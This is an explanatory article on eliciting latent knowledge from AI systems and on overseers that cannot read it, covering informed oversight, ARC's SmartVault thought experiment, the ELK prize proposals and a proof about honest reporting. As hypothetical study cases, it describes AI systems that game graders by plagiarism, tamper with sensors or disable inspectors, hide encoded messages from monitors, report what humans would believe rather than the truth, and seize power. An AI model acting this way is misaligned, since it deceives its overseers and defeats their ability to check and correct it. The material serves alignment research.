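# Latent knowledge in reinforcement-learning agents and the overseers that cannot read it

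## What an agent can know that its overseer cannot use

In machine learning, latent knowledge is information that a neural network represents internally but does not state in its outputs. The issue is sharpest for systems that act, such as a network that steers a robot or plays chess, because their outputs are moves, and a move reveals very little of what the network computed to choose it. To find out whether a move was good, people usually rely on an overseer, which is a person or a second model that judges an agent's actions or answers questions about them. A problem arises when the agent represents a fact that would have changed the overseer's verdict, but the overseer judges without it.

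### Agents, policies and activations

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. At every step the agent, the system that chooses the actions, receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so as to raise the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. What comes out of training is a policy, a rule $\pi(a \mid o)$ that gives a probability for each action $a$ when the observation is $o$. (An agent with memory uses its whole history of observations in place of $o$.) Here a neural network usually computes the policy. Its weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, change with every observation, and if the network has worked out that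 a shelf is about to fall, the activations are where that would show.

Reward of this kind never depends on what the agent states. The owners of a warehouse robot reward it for parcels delivered, and it has no way to answer questions. So an agent can learn how to act without learning a fact that someone could state. Suppose the robot brakes in front of a certain doorway. Training may have produced a reflex to brake there. Or the network may estimate, from a shadow on the floor, how likely it is that a person is standing behind the door, and brake when the probability is high. On most days the two designs behave the same way, but only the second contains a fact that someone could extract. Similarly, most cyclists start a turn by briefly steering the other way, but few could tell you that they do this.

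Some agents also contain a world model, which predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. Engineers can build one as a separate module, but training can also produce something like one inside a network that nobody designed for the purpose. Finding out whether this has happened in a particular network requires experiments.

In what follows, an agent knows a fact if its activations carry the information in a form that another model could learn to read. This does not imply that the agent understands the fact or is aware of it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts a system as having beliefs about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it. That criterion is too narrow for latent knowledge, because the systems of interest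 are those that cannot answer.

Researchers usually check whether an agent represents a fact by training a probe, a small model that predicts the fact from the agent's activations without changing the agent's network. The simplest probe takes the list of activations $h$, computes $w \cdot h + b$, and converts the result into a probability. Researchers collect moments when they already know the answer, record the activations at each, fit $w$ and $b$ on some of the moments, and test on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the policy uses it. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since a larger probe or one trained on another layer might have done better.

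### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators intend), argued in 2016 that making the overseer cleverer is not enough. The difficulty he described is called informed oversight. Taylor and colleagues, who credit him, illustrate it with a program that learns to write novels and a human who assesses them. The program may be much less intelligent than the human, but it can still get a good mark by copying an existing novel and rewording it enough to defeat a text search, because copying is easier than detecting a copy. The human would recognize the copy at once with both books side by side but, unlike the program, does not have the original.

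They distinguish this problem from scalable oversight, the problem of overseeing many actions with limited human feedback. More feedback would not help the reader of the plagiarised novel, who would misjudge it every time because they cannot detect the plagiarism.

*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a more formal version. A weak agent A produces an action $y$. A strong overseer B cares about the action's true value $U(y)$ and gives a reward $B(y)$. The arrangement works if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot use anything it has computed to predict whether B's estimate is too high or too low. Anything that raises the expected reward then also raises the expected value.

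Oversight fails when the agent, A, has computed something that its overseer, B, has not. Suppose A's task is to output part of a solution to a large Sudoku that has many solutions. A solves the whole grid and submits half of it. B can also solve the puzzle, but most solutions disagree with A's half, so B cannot tell whether that half extends to a full solution. If B gives A's half a reward of 0.5, a half-grid of plausible guesses would also earn 0.5, so A has no incentive to solve the puzzle.

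A commenter below the entry points out that the Sudoku agent can justify itself, which seems easy to miss.

A only has to show the rest of the grid, and B can reward it for doing so. In the entry's other, harder example, A draws pictures of cats, and B must make sure that none of them hides a message to a third party. If A encrypts the message and puts it in the lowest-order bits of the image, where an innocent picture has random noise, B has no effective way to tell the message from noise. A holds the proof that a picture contains a message, but no short proof exists that a picture is clean. The commenter asks how to get an agent to hand over the evidence against its own action.

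According to Taylor and colleagues, Christiano suggested training the system to output a report along with each action. For the novelist, the report might list the works the story copies from. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what form a report should take if it also has to cover offences nobody thought of in advance. The commenter on Arbital worries that if the agent earns a bonus for informative reports and also picks the action, training will favour actions that lend themselves to informative reports, whether or not they are good.

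The alternative is to let B look at A's internal workings, so that B has all the information A has. The Arbital entry also considers this, but notes that B must then understand something about how A is built.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano returned to the problem and framed it in terms of information. Suppose someone trains a model to predict what Alice will say next. The predictions can be checked against her actual words, so training can continue until they are excellent. A model that good may well contain a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, since her thoughts help to explain her words. But asking it "What is Alice thinking?" won't retrieve that representation, because the model outputs only what Alice would say. One can only infer her thoughts from what it predicts she would say in different situations, much as one would infer them from talking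 to Alice herself.

Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it directly using other accessible information, or if they can get it by transfer. Transfer happens when a model trained on checkable answers also answers other questions correctly, as when a model trained to forecast the next day is also right about the next month. Information that people cannot get by checking, transfer, or a combination of the two is inaccessible. What a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much money the account holder really has may not be. Christiano does not claim that the line is sharp. Some information is easier to check than other information, and he was unsure whether long-range forecasts transfer at all.

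*Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explainer, uses a looser definition, which covers anything a model knows that an outside agent cannot reliably learn. It argues that competition will make the problem worse, because in complex domains systems with more latent information will beat those with less. One commenter objects that the examples are all slightly off, because people can name them ("what Alice is thinking", for instance) but could not name information that really does not fit human ways of understanding the world. The objection is fair, and it limits any measurement, since an experimenter can only score questions that somebody can phrase.

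### The elicitation gap

To compare experiments that report their results in different ways, it helps to have one number. Take a set of questions whose answers the experimenters can check. The elicitation gap, in the working definition used here, is

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy from the agent's activations} - \text{accuracy of the overseer}.$$

In a hypothetical simulation of the warehouse, the experimenters pick 100 moments and ask whether the shelf will fall within ten seconds if the robot takes the lowest parcel. They get the true answers by running the simulation. The overseer, a language model that watches the video, is right 62 times, and a probe on the robot's activations is right 91 times, a gap of 29 percentage points.

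That figure can mislead. If the shelf holds in 60 of the 100 cases, an overseer that always answers "it will hold" scores 60, so a score of 62 shows little knowledge. If the same kind of probe scores 88 when it reads the camera images with no agent involved, most of the information was already in the images, and the robot's activations added only 3 points. The subtraction also doesn't show which questions each got right. If the overseer scores 62 and the probe 91, only the probe is right on 29 to 38 questions, and only the overseer is right on 0 to 9.

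*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) has a related measure, "performance gap recovered", which gives the share of a gap that a method closes:

$$\frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In the warehouse example, the overseer's score of 62 is the floor and the probe's score of 91 is the ceiling. A method that scored 80 without seeing any correct answers would recover (80 − 62)/(91 − 62), or about 62 per cent, of the gap. The paper takes both its floor and its ceiling from probes, and scores them by how well they rank true statements above false ones, so its percentages do not convert directly into shares of the gap defined above.

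The gap covers questions that somebody can check, whereas Christiano is concerned with questions that nobody can. Experimenters work around this by withholding the answers from the overseer to simulate a case where nobody knows them. A method that succeeds under those conditions may not succeed when nobody actually knows the answers, so relying on it there assumes that its success will transfer.

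"Elicitation gap" also has an older meaning in capability testing, the shortfall between what a model achieves in a test and what it could achieve with better prompts, tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) traces this meaning to groups that evaluate new AI models. One of them, METR (2024), tells evaluators to aim for the abilities a model could reach with a plausible amount of extra work. They should fix a failure caused by a bug that cuts off the task instructions, but accept one where the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept and their best efforts do not fix it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which good elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Better performance closes this kind of gap, but the gap between what an agent's activations contain and what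 its overseer can use can remain large even when the agent performs perfectly.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

The overseer watches the robot reach for the lowest parcel and answers that the shelf will hold, but it falls. Any of four things may have gone wrong, and the eight cases below differ in which one did.

The robot may never have represented the danger, which we call absence. If it takes parcels from the top out of habit, and nothing in its activations tracks stability, no reader, however good, will find the fact there. A probe that does no better than guessing is only weak evidence of absence, for the reasons given earlier.

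Alternatively, the robot may track stability while the overseer sees only the video, which is a failure of access. The Sudoku overseer has the same problem, since it sees half a grid and none of the working. Experimenters can test for this failure by giving the overseer the agent's activations and checking whether the overseer's accuracy rises.

Access to an agent's activations may not make an overseer more accurate, because the activations are a long list of numbers and the overseer may never have learned what they represent. Arbital points out this problem, which is a failure of decoding. Training on labelled examples may fix it, but is less likely to work when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the network's concepts do not correspond to the ones people use in their questions. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes a hypothetical model that attributes Alice's cough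 to exotic nanobots, while the people questioning it have no concept of nanobots. The closest answer in their terms is "Alice is sick", which leaves out the nanobots, the part they would most want to know about.

The last possibility is that the overseer could decode the activations but learned to give a different answer because its trainers rewarded answers that people found believable, in which case the fault is in the training target. The same explainer gives the example of Bob, who refuses ice cream every third day. Today is a refusal day, and it is also cold. When asked to explain the prediction that Bob will refuse, a model does better with a human judge by citing the cold, which sounds plausible, even though the three-day cycle is the real reason. Human bias is only part of the problem, because a capable model can already predict what its judge will accept but needs extra machinery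 to translate its internal state into a true explanation. Training that favors simple solutions may therefore produce the convincing answer. Later work calls a model that reports what the network represents as true a direct translator, and one that reports what the human evaluator would believe a human simulator.

An overseer may give wrong answers because it cannot read the agent's activations or because its training taught it to match human belief. These failures are hard to tell apart from outside, since an overseer that cannot read the activations relies on the video and makes the same mistakes as a human viewer. One test is to retrain the overseer on the same activations with the true answers, including those for shelves that fool people. If it then does well on new shelves of that kind, the activations were readable, and the original failure was at least partly due to what its trainers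 had rewarded.

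## The guarded diamond: two reporters that give the same answers in training

Retraining an overseer on the true answers only works if someone knows them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, looked for a training method that didn't need those answers. Their thought experiment, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks whether a diamond is still in its vault. The question is clear, so nobody can blame a wrong answer on vague wording.

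### A vault that plans by predicting video

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that, in the right combination, can stop very sophisticated robberies. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough themselves, so an AI system does it. A predictor takes the start of a video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault carries them out. People rate some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

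Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. People can still judge the outcome, because they only have to check whether a video shows a diamond on the pedestal.

But the planner searches for plans that produce good video. A plan that stops the thief and a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake get the same rating if both end with a diamond on screen. Adding cameras or sending someone to look would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues treat that person as one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the person and writes the report itself. They also want to avoid a world where owners keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

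The predictor, however, has to predict the video correctly. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and the screen rips an hour later, the predictor can foresee the rip only if something in its internal state tracks the screen. So that state probably contains the information that people lack. The proposal is to attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. If the reporter answers "no" when someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

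The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, people can follow everything it does, and any tampering is clumsy enough for them to spot. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The hope is that it will keep answering correctly when the AI's plans become too clever for people to follow.

### Two Bayes nets

To find out what this training might produce, the authors assume that the predictor works in a particular way. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows that show which nodes depend directly on which. The probability of a complete state of affairs is

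$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i),$$

where the parents of a node are the nodes with arrows into it. Inference means fixing the nodes whose values one has observed and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, and infers everything else, including the second part of the video.

The people who label the data also have a Bayes net, but with different nodes. The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, with each node's value being whatever is at that point. The human net has a node for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

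*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that neither people nor neural networks are this tidy. The case only needs to be possible, because the paper seeks a training method that works regardless of how the predictor works internally.

A direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. It searches the points in space for the one that holds the diamond and sets the human location node to match. A human simulator takes only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor, and computes what a person who had seen them would conclude.

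### Why both reporters reach zero loss

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $a$ the actions, $v$ the whole video and $q$ a question. The direct translator computes an answer $D(q, z)$ and the human simulator computes $H(q, v, a)$. The label $y$ is the answer a person gave after seeing $v$ and $a$. A perfect simulation of that person gives the same answer, right or wrong, so $H(q, v, a) = y$ on every example and the human simulator's loss is zero.

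Now suppose that every label is right. The predictor also represents these easy cases correctly, so $D(q, z)$ is the true answer. So is $y$. The direct translator's loss is therefore zero as well, and no formula that only compares answers with labels can tell the two reporters apart. With the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the cases look like this:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
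|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief takes it behind a badly fitted photograph | Photograph with visible edges | No | No | No |
| Later: a clever plan leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is the one that matters, and the training data contain nothing like it.

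A single wrong label makes training favour the human simulator, which copies the mistake, over the direct translator, which is penalised for answering correctly. A data set of a billion labels would need an error rate below one in a billion to avoid this. Christiano and colleagues think careful work could get errors low enough. Trainers could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is better, have an AI critic point out how the person might be mistaken, and recheck the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the reporter.

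Clean labels still leave a tie. Which reporter comes out then depends on the inductive bias of training, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. (The 2026 theorem in the next section proves that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty.)

### Making the overseer stronger

The search for a fix is set up as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it produces a bad reporter. The breaker has to show that the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer even though the predictor has the information to give the right one.

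The builder's first idea is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then says what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The viewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer gives the wrong answer, and training penalizes it.

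Training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels and fail only later, when the planner exploits something humans don't know. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a fact about transistors that lets innocent-looking instructions corrupt the computer's memory.

The next idea is to extend human knowledge with AI assistants. The best-known schemes, debate and iterated amplification, roughly work by breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" grants that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope, but objects to the amount of computation they could need. The predictor gained its knowledge through gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains a neural network, and nothing required that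 knowledge to be understandable. The assistants have to reach the same knowledge through hypotheses, experiments and explanations that people can follow. Training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why.

If the explanations take far more computation than running the vault, people in a hurry will skip them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore accepts only methods that need slightly more computation than the unsafe system. With so little extra computation, the assistants may miss some of what the predictor knows, and the reporter can imitate a person who has those same assistants.

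A third idea, called imitative generalization, has people adopt the predictor's way of modelling the world. An algorithm searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the videos best, and people then label the data with the improved net. But the best net for predicting video may have no node for "diamond", so people who adopted it could predict every frame and still be unable to say where the diamond is.

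### When the predictor has no concept of a diamond

This is ontology mismatch again, as with the nanobots and Alice's cough. The standard example is a predictor that represents atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but the situation unlikely. A predictor might also make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes. Christiano's group worries most about a messy mismatch, where nobody could describe the predictor's concepts as more or less detailed than human ones. They thought large language models might already do some of their processing this way, since researchers could recognise only some of the structures inside them.

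They only require a reporter to answer questions that already have a clear meaning for people. It may describe anything else as chance or as something beyond human understanding. Suppose people believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If the cause was a virus, "there was a miasma" is an acceptable answer, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. If somebody poisoned the guests, the same answer is wrong. This limit sets aside the case of information that people could not even name, but does not solve it.

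A mismatch also need not be permanent. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of aliens who simulate our universe and hand us the code. Working out the universe's rules unaided might take us tens of thousands of years, but with the running code we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The right match is expected to be obvious once someone finds it, but the paper has no way to recognise the right match for an arbitrary Bayes net.

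### Penalties for the human simulator

Since the labels cannot separate the two reporters, the builder can add a penalty $R$ for some feature of the reporter itself:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{answer loss} + \lambda R,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Both answer losses are zero, so whichever reporter has the smaller $R$ wins.

If $R$ measures complexity, it favours the direct translator only when the mismatch between the predictor's net and the human net is small enough. The translator needs a dictionary between the two nets, which gets longer as the mismatch grows. A human simulator has to contain the whole human net, but the size of that net does not grow with the mismatch. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly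 three comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor tracks single cells. The people of this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they believe in objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. To find such an object among the cells, the translator must store its exact pattern. For objects of thousands of cells, it would have to store thousands of positions. The rules by which people reason about objects would grow much more slowly, so beyond some object size the human simulator is simpler than the translator.

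A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor's net has $10^{13}$ nodes, even looking things up takes a lot of computation, while simulating a person takes no more than before. The authors were more hopeful about this penalty because somebody might find questions that are hard for a simulated human to answer but easy for the translator. Questions about an encrypted message would not work, because both reporters might well fail to answer them.

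Another proposal depends on which part of the predictor's state the reporter reads. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which people can interpret for themselves and which the predictor computes last. The translator could read only the earlier nodes that represent the diamond. So the builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it uses. In the case of the screen that rips, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator also needs the predictor to work out whether the rip will reveal it.

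The breaker replies with a better thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then tries to steal the real one. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will succeed. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to believe it is will finish before the honest one.

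The builder could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors, because a translator depends on the exact meaning of one predictor's nodes, while a human simulator works with any predictor whose video it can find. But training can still produce a human simulator that first spot-checks the predictor and outputs nonsense if it is not the expected one. This check can be simple if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation built on a few physical laws would.

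Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many videos. In one example, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, which happens 1 per cent of the time. In another 1 per cent of cases, the vault tampers with the sensors so that the diamond only looks safe. Some plans share a feature that people notice but think harmless, such as repeatedly reading one spot in memory. The feature actually helps corrupt the camera, and the predictor assigns these plans a 49 per cent chance of tampering. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. The human simulator can explain this only by tampering or by the diamond really being safe, and it assigns the two equal probability. Over many videos it reports tampering in 25 per cent of cases, a safe diamond in 25 per cent, and almost never both, although the two would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases if they were independent.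 The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 per cent, and treats the two as independent.

If an examiner penalised the human simulator's odd pattern, training could produce a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that the examiner would find suspicious, and adjusts the answers to remove them. This reporter would have to identify where human beliefs are mistaken, but a model twice the size of the human net might be enough for that, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call this counterexample far from conclusive. The breaker's case against consistency checks seems to need more support than the case against any other penalty.

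### The prize of 2022

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for training methods submitted by 15 February 2022. An entry had to handle every counterexample already published, but it did not have to solve the problem. The organisers doubted that better data alone would be enough, and were most interested in methods that use the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

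The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. Thirty-two won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won a $50,000 prize, and most entries explored ideas that the organisers had already considered. The post describes the main families of proposals and gives a counterexample for each.

Several entrants wanted to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. If two videos are identical but the diamond is gone in only one of the two worlds, a human simulator gives the same answer both times and a direct translator does not. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then picks one using the predictor's activations as a random seed. If a viewer would allow a 10 per cent chance of theft, the reporter announces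 a theft in about a tenth of such cases. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but do not depend on whether the diamond was stolen.

The largest group of winners tried to fix this by requiring the variation to be useful. A second AI receives the reporter's answers and uses them for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, and the reporter's reward depends on how well it does. Random answers are hard to use, but a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants dealt with that by restricting the wording and checking answers against one another. In the remaining counterexample, the reporter hides the code in its answers about facts that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Questions about the moon can be left out, but the reporter must be asked whether someone has tampered with the camera,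 and the video doesn't settle that either if the tampering is good.

Another proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly between similar cases. A thief might put up the screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on until it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator then switches from "stolen" to "safe", even though the last two attempts were nearly identical. The penalty would catch this if small changes in the predictor's state always meant small changes in the world. That condition fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because adding "not" greatly changes the meaning while barely changing the state.

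Three entries proposed a sequence of ever larger predictors, each with a reporter only slightly different from the one before. The first reporter might well be honest, and making only small changes might keep the later ones honest. Many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. But if a predictor starts to use a second way of modelling the world, even slightly, an honest reporter needs a whole new way of translating that model into human terms. Adding a human simulator for the new part could be a smaller change, and the reporter's honesty would then depend on how the predictor happens to store each fact.

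The organisers were less sure about a plan to compress the predictor's state so that it kept enough information to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the video. The compressor could defeat the plan by running the human simulation itself and passing on only the conclusions, but they did not know whether it could do this with a realistic amount of computation.

Some entrants went back to strengthening the overseer, using a series of increasingly careful human judges. They would train the reporter on the first $N$ judges and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to give the answers of an imaginary judge who is somewhat better than the $N$th but still misses the best tampering.

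### Can a reporter make any answers come true?

A logician could raise the more basic objection that any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation, meaning some choice of what the words refer to. When a reporter learns to translate, the sentences are the labels, and their words refer to parts of the predictor's state. Training might then attach the word "diamond" to activations that represent eggs, if that makes the labels true.

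Suppose the dictionary takes $b$ bits to write down and stays the same for every video. There are at most $2^b$ such dictionaries, but $N$ yes-or-no labels can form $2^N$ patterns. With $b = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the dictionaries can match at most one pattern in $2^{9000}$. A short dictionary that fits all 10,000 labels therefore almost certainly reflects a real regularity, and an accidental link between diamonds and eggs will fail on new videos.

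A long dictionary has no such protection. If the mismatch is so severe that an honest translation needs more bits than there are labels, some dictionary of that length could fit almost anything. Christiano and colleagues concede the same problem in interpretability research, which tries to read a network's internals directly. In the hard cases, they write, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure researchers are looking for.

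The count also fails if the reporter builds a new dictionary for every video. It could work out what a person would say and then choose an interpretation that makes that answer true. This procedure is short even though the dictionaries it produces are long. Such a reporter is in effect a human simulator with a translation attached, and it fits every label. So the objection is right that truth under some interpretation is too weak a requirement, and something besides the answers has to determine the interpretation.

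Christiano and colleagues were most excited by the idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose one neuron represents "diamond in the room after 10 minutes", another represents "after 11 minutes", and a strong connection links them. A direct translator's answers about the two times agree because of that connection, while a human simulator's agree because it searches for a coherent story. They could not yet say what counts as a reason, or how to train for one.

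### An agent with no separate predictor

Model-free reinforcement learning trains an agent from reward alone, without a separate predictor to question. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the problem carries over "almost verbatim" to such agents, and to any other system trained by gradient descent that has acquired knowledge useful for its task. In another footnote, they note that a more realistic SmartVault might learn a policy, or a value function that estimates future reward, and that latent knowledge would matter in either case.

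"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" states its problem generally, with video prediction as one example and reinforcement learning as another. The trainers start with any network and its training objective, and must produce a version that also answers questions, performs about as well and runs in about the same time. This version must never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The paper doesn't define knowing, but it gives two signs of it. Some feature of the computation should track the fact reliably, and this tracking should help the network do better at its task. A probe can establish only the first sign. The warehouse robot with a reflex to brake at the doorway shows neither, so a reporter would have nothing to translate.

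That makes an agent a harder case than the footnote suggests. The SmartVault's predictor cannot foresee the ripped screen without tracking it, so a correct prediction is evidence of knowledge. Because an agent's successful action doesn't provide that evidence, experimenters have to show that the agent knows a fact before they can blame a reporter for leaving it out. The penalty for reading the predicted video would also need a new target, since an agent may never predict a video.

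In the long term, the authors hope to avoid training such agents. They imagine Cakey, a system that earns a score from 1 to 10 for every cake it bakes and ends up seizing power so that everyone has to give it a 10. They would rather extract the knowledge that makes Cakey's cakes so good, in a form people can use for better purposes. Parts of that knowledge would be opaque, so a reporter would have to translate them.

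### How much a worst case proves

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for reasoning about the worst case. The first is that a method that relies on people checking an AI's work could fail soon after the AI surpasses them, perhaps with little warning. The second is that testing an idea on paper takes much less time than training a network. But a counterexample shows only that a bad reporter could fit the training data, not how often training would find one, and ARC acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

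Christiano and colleagues say that optimists tend to hold one of two views. Some expect the problem to be easy, either because training on easy questions will generalise to honest answers on hard ones or because some other method will work in practice. Others expect it to become serious only for systems far beyond human ability, and think weaker AIs, which people can still supervise, will help solve it first. Christiano gave about even odds that some solution works even in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

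In the online post *elk shaving*, a critic calls the report "an incredibly narrow slice in reasoning space". A respondent argues that the Bayes nets only make the idea concrete, and that the work is largely about overcoming the limits of methods such as debate. Both have a point, because one possible failure is enough to refute the claim that a method works for every network, but it is poor evidence about any particular network.

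The worst case may still be too optimistic in one respect. The proposals are all attempts to design a loss that an honest reporter would minimise, and they rely on training to then find that reporter. Training could fail to find it if there is no efficient way to recognise tampering. Similarly, if no efficient test for prime numbers existed, nobody could train a network to recognise large primes, however well they rewarded it.

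The practical advice in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is less demanding than its theory. If there were a powerful AI and little time to prepare, the paper suggests training many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treating a plan as unsafe if any of them reports tampering. It argues that a reporter that does well in training and fails later has most likely drifted towards reporting what people would believe, so a reporter that mentions something people would not have noticed deserves attention even if most of the others disagree. This works if at least one reporter answers honestly on the hard cases. Experiments are needed to find out whether any does, and researchers have since built data sets that imitate the vault.

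## The weather reporter: a proof that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

In the guarded vault example, a human simulator could fit clean training data as well as an honest direct translator. This left open whether a better reward scheme could guarantee the direct translator. A formal proof from June 2026 shows that a large class of reward schemes cannot. In the proof's example, an AI has to report whether the sun is shining at a place where no instrument measures sunshine.

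### The weather station as a diagram

Suppose the agent can read a thermometer and a humidity gauge. A causal influence diagram of the station is a Bayes net with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for what happens in the world, here the sunshine $Y$ and the two readings. A decision node $D$ holds the agent's answer, and a utility node $U$ holds its reward. The arrows into $D$ come from the readings and the question, which the agent observes before it answers. The diagram gives probabilities for every node except $D$, whose probabilities come from the agent's policy $\pi(D \mid \mathrm{pa}^D)$, where $\mathrm{pa}^D$ stands for the values the agent observes.

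The arrows have to run from causes to effects. A net with an arrow from temperature to sunshine could fit the weather records just as well as one with the arrow reversed, but it would predict that holding a lamp to the thermometer brings out the sun. The lamp is an intervention, which replaces the way one variable gets its value and leaves the rest alone. If an intervention gives the variable $X_k$ a new distribution $\sigma$, only one factor in the product changes:

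$$P_\sigma(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sigma(x_k) \prod_{i \neq k} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

Each intervention produces a distribution shift, a change in how often the agent meets each situation. The proof treats an agent as a map $\Gamma$ that takes a shift $\sigma$ and returns a policy. A single policy for ordinary days would not be enough, because two agents can give the same answers on all of those days and different answers once somebody brings a lamp. The map is an idealisation, since a real network does not receive $\sigma$ as an input.

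The developers can observe the readings, the question and the answer, but not the sunshine, which is therefore latent. They can base the reward only on what they observe, so they cannot simply reward the agent for answers that match the sunshine. Their training algorithm works from records that list the shift, the policy in use, the observed values and the reward, but not the agent's activations.

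### True answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of $Y$. Whether it is honest depends on the agent's own model of the world, written $\mathcal{M}^A$ to distinguish it from the correct model $\mathcal{M}^*$. The answer $y$ is honest if no other answer is more probable in the agent's model, given what the agent observes:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}.$$

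So an honest answer is a best guess. When there are more than two possibilities, the agent may think that even its best guess is probably wrong. If it gives sun a probability of 40 per cent, rain 35 and fog 25, its honest answer is still "sun". A question about probabilities would need a different definition of an honest answer.

A football referee can be honest and still make a wrong call. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, and he passes on one of their mistakes. Nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but he honestly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He had all the information he needed, and his mistake comes from a bad model of the world.

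If an infallible video review later rewards each referee for every correct call, both can expect to do best by announcing what they think most likely. Rewarding truth encourages honesty as long as somebody can check. Forecasters have long used scoring rules that work this way, and in some auctions bidders do best by bidding what the object is really worth to them. But these schemes must deliver their rewards in the case at hand, whereas the weather reporter must stay honest even on days when nobody will ever learn whether the sun shone.

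### When an honest agent is also right

The first theorem is that if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer to a question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. This justifies rewarding true answers where developers can check them.

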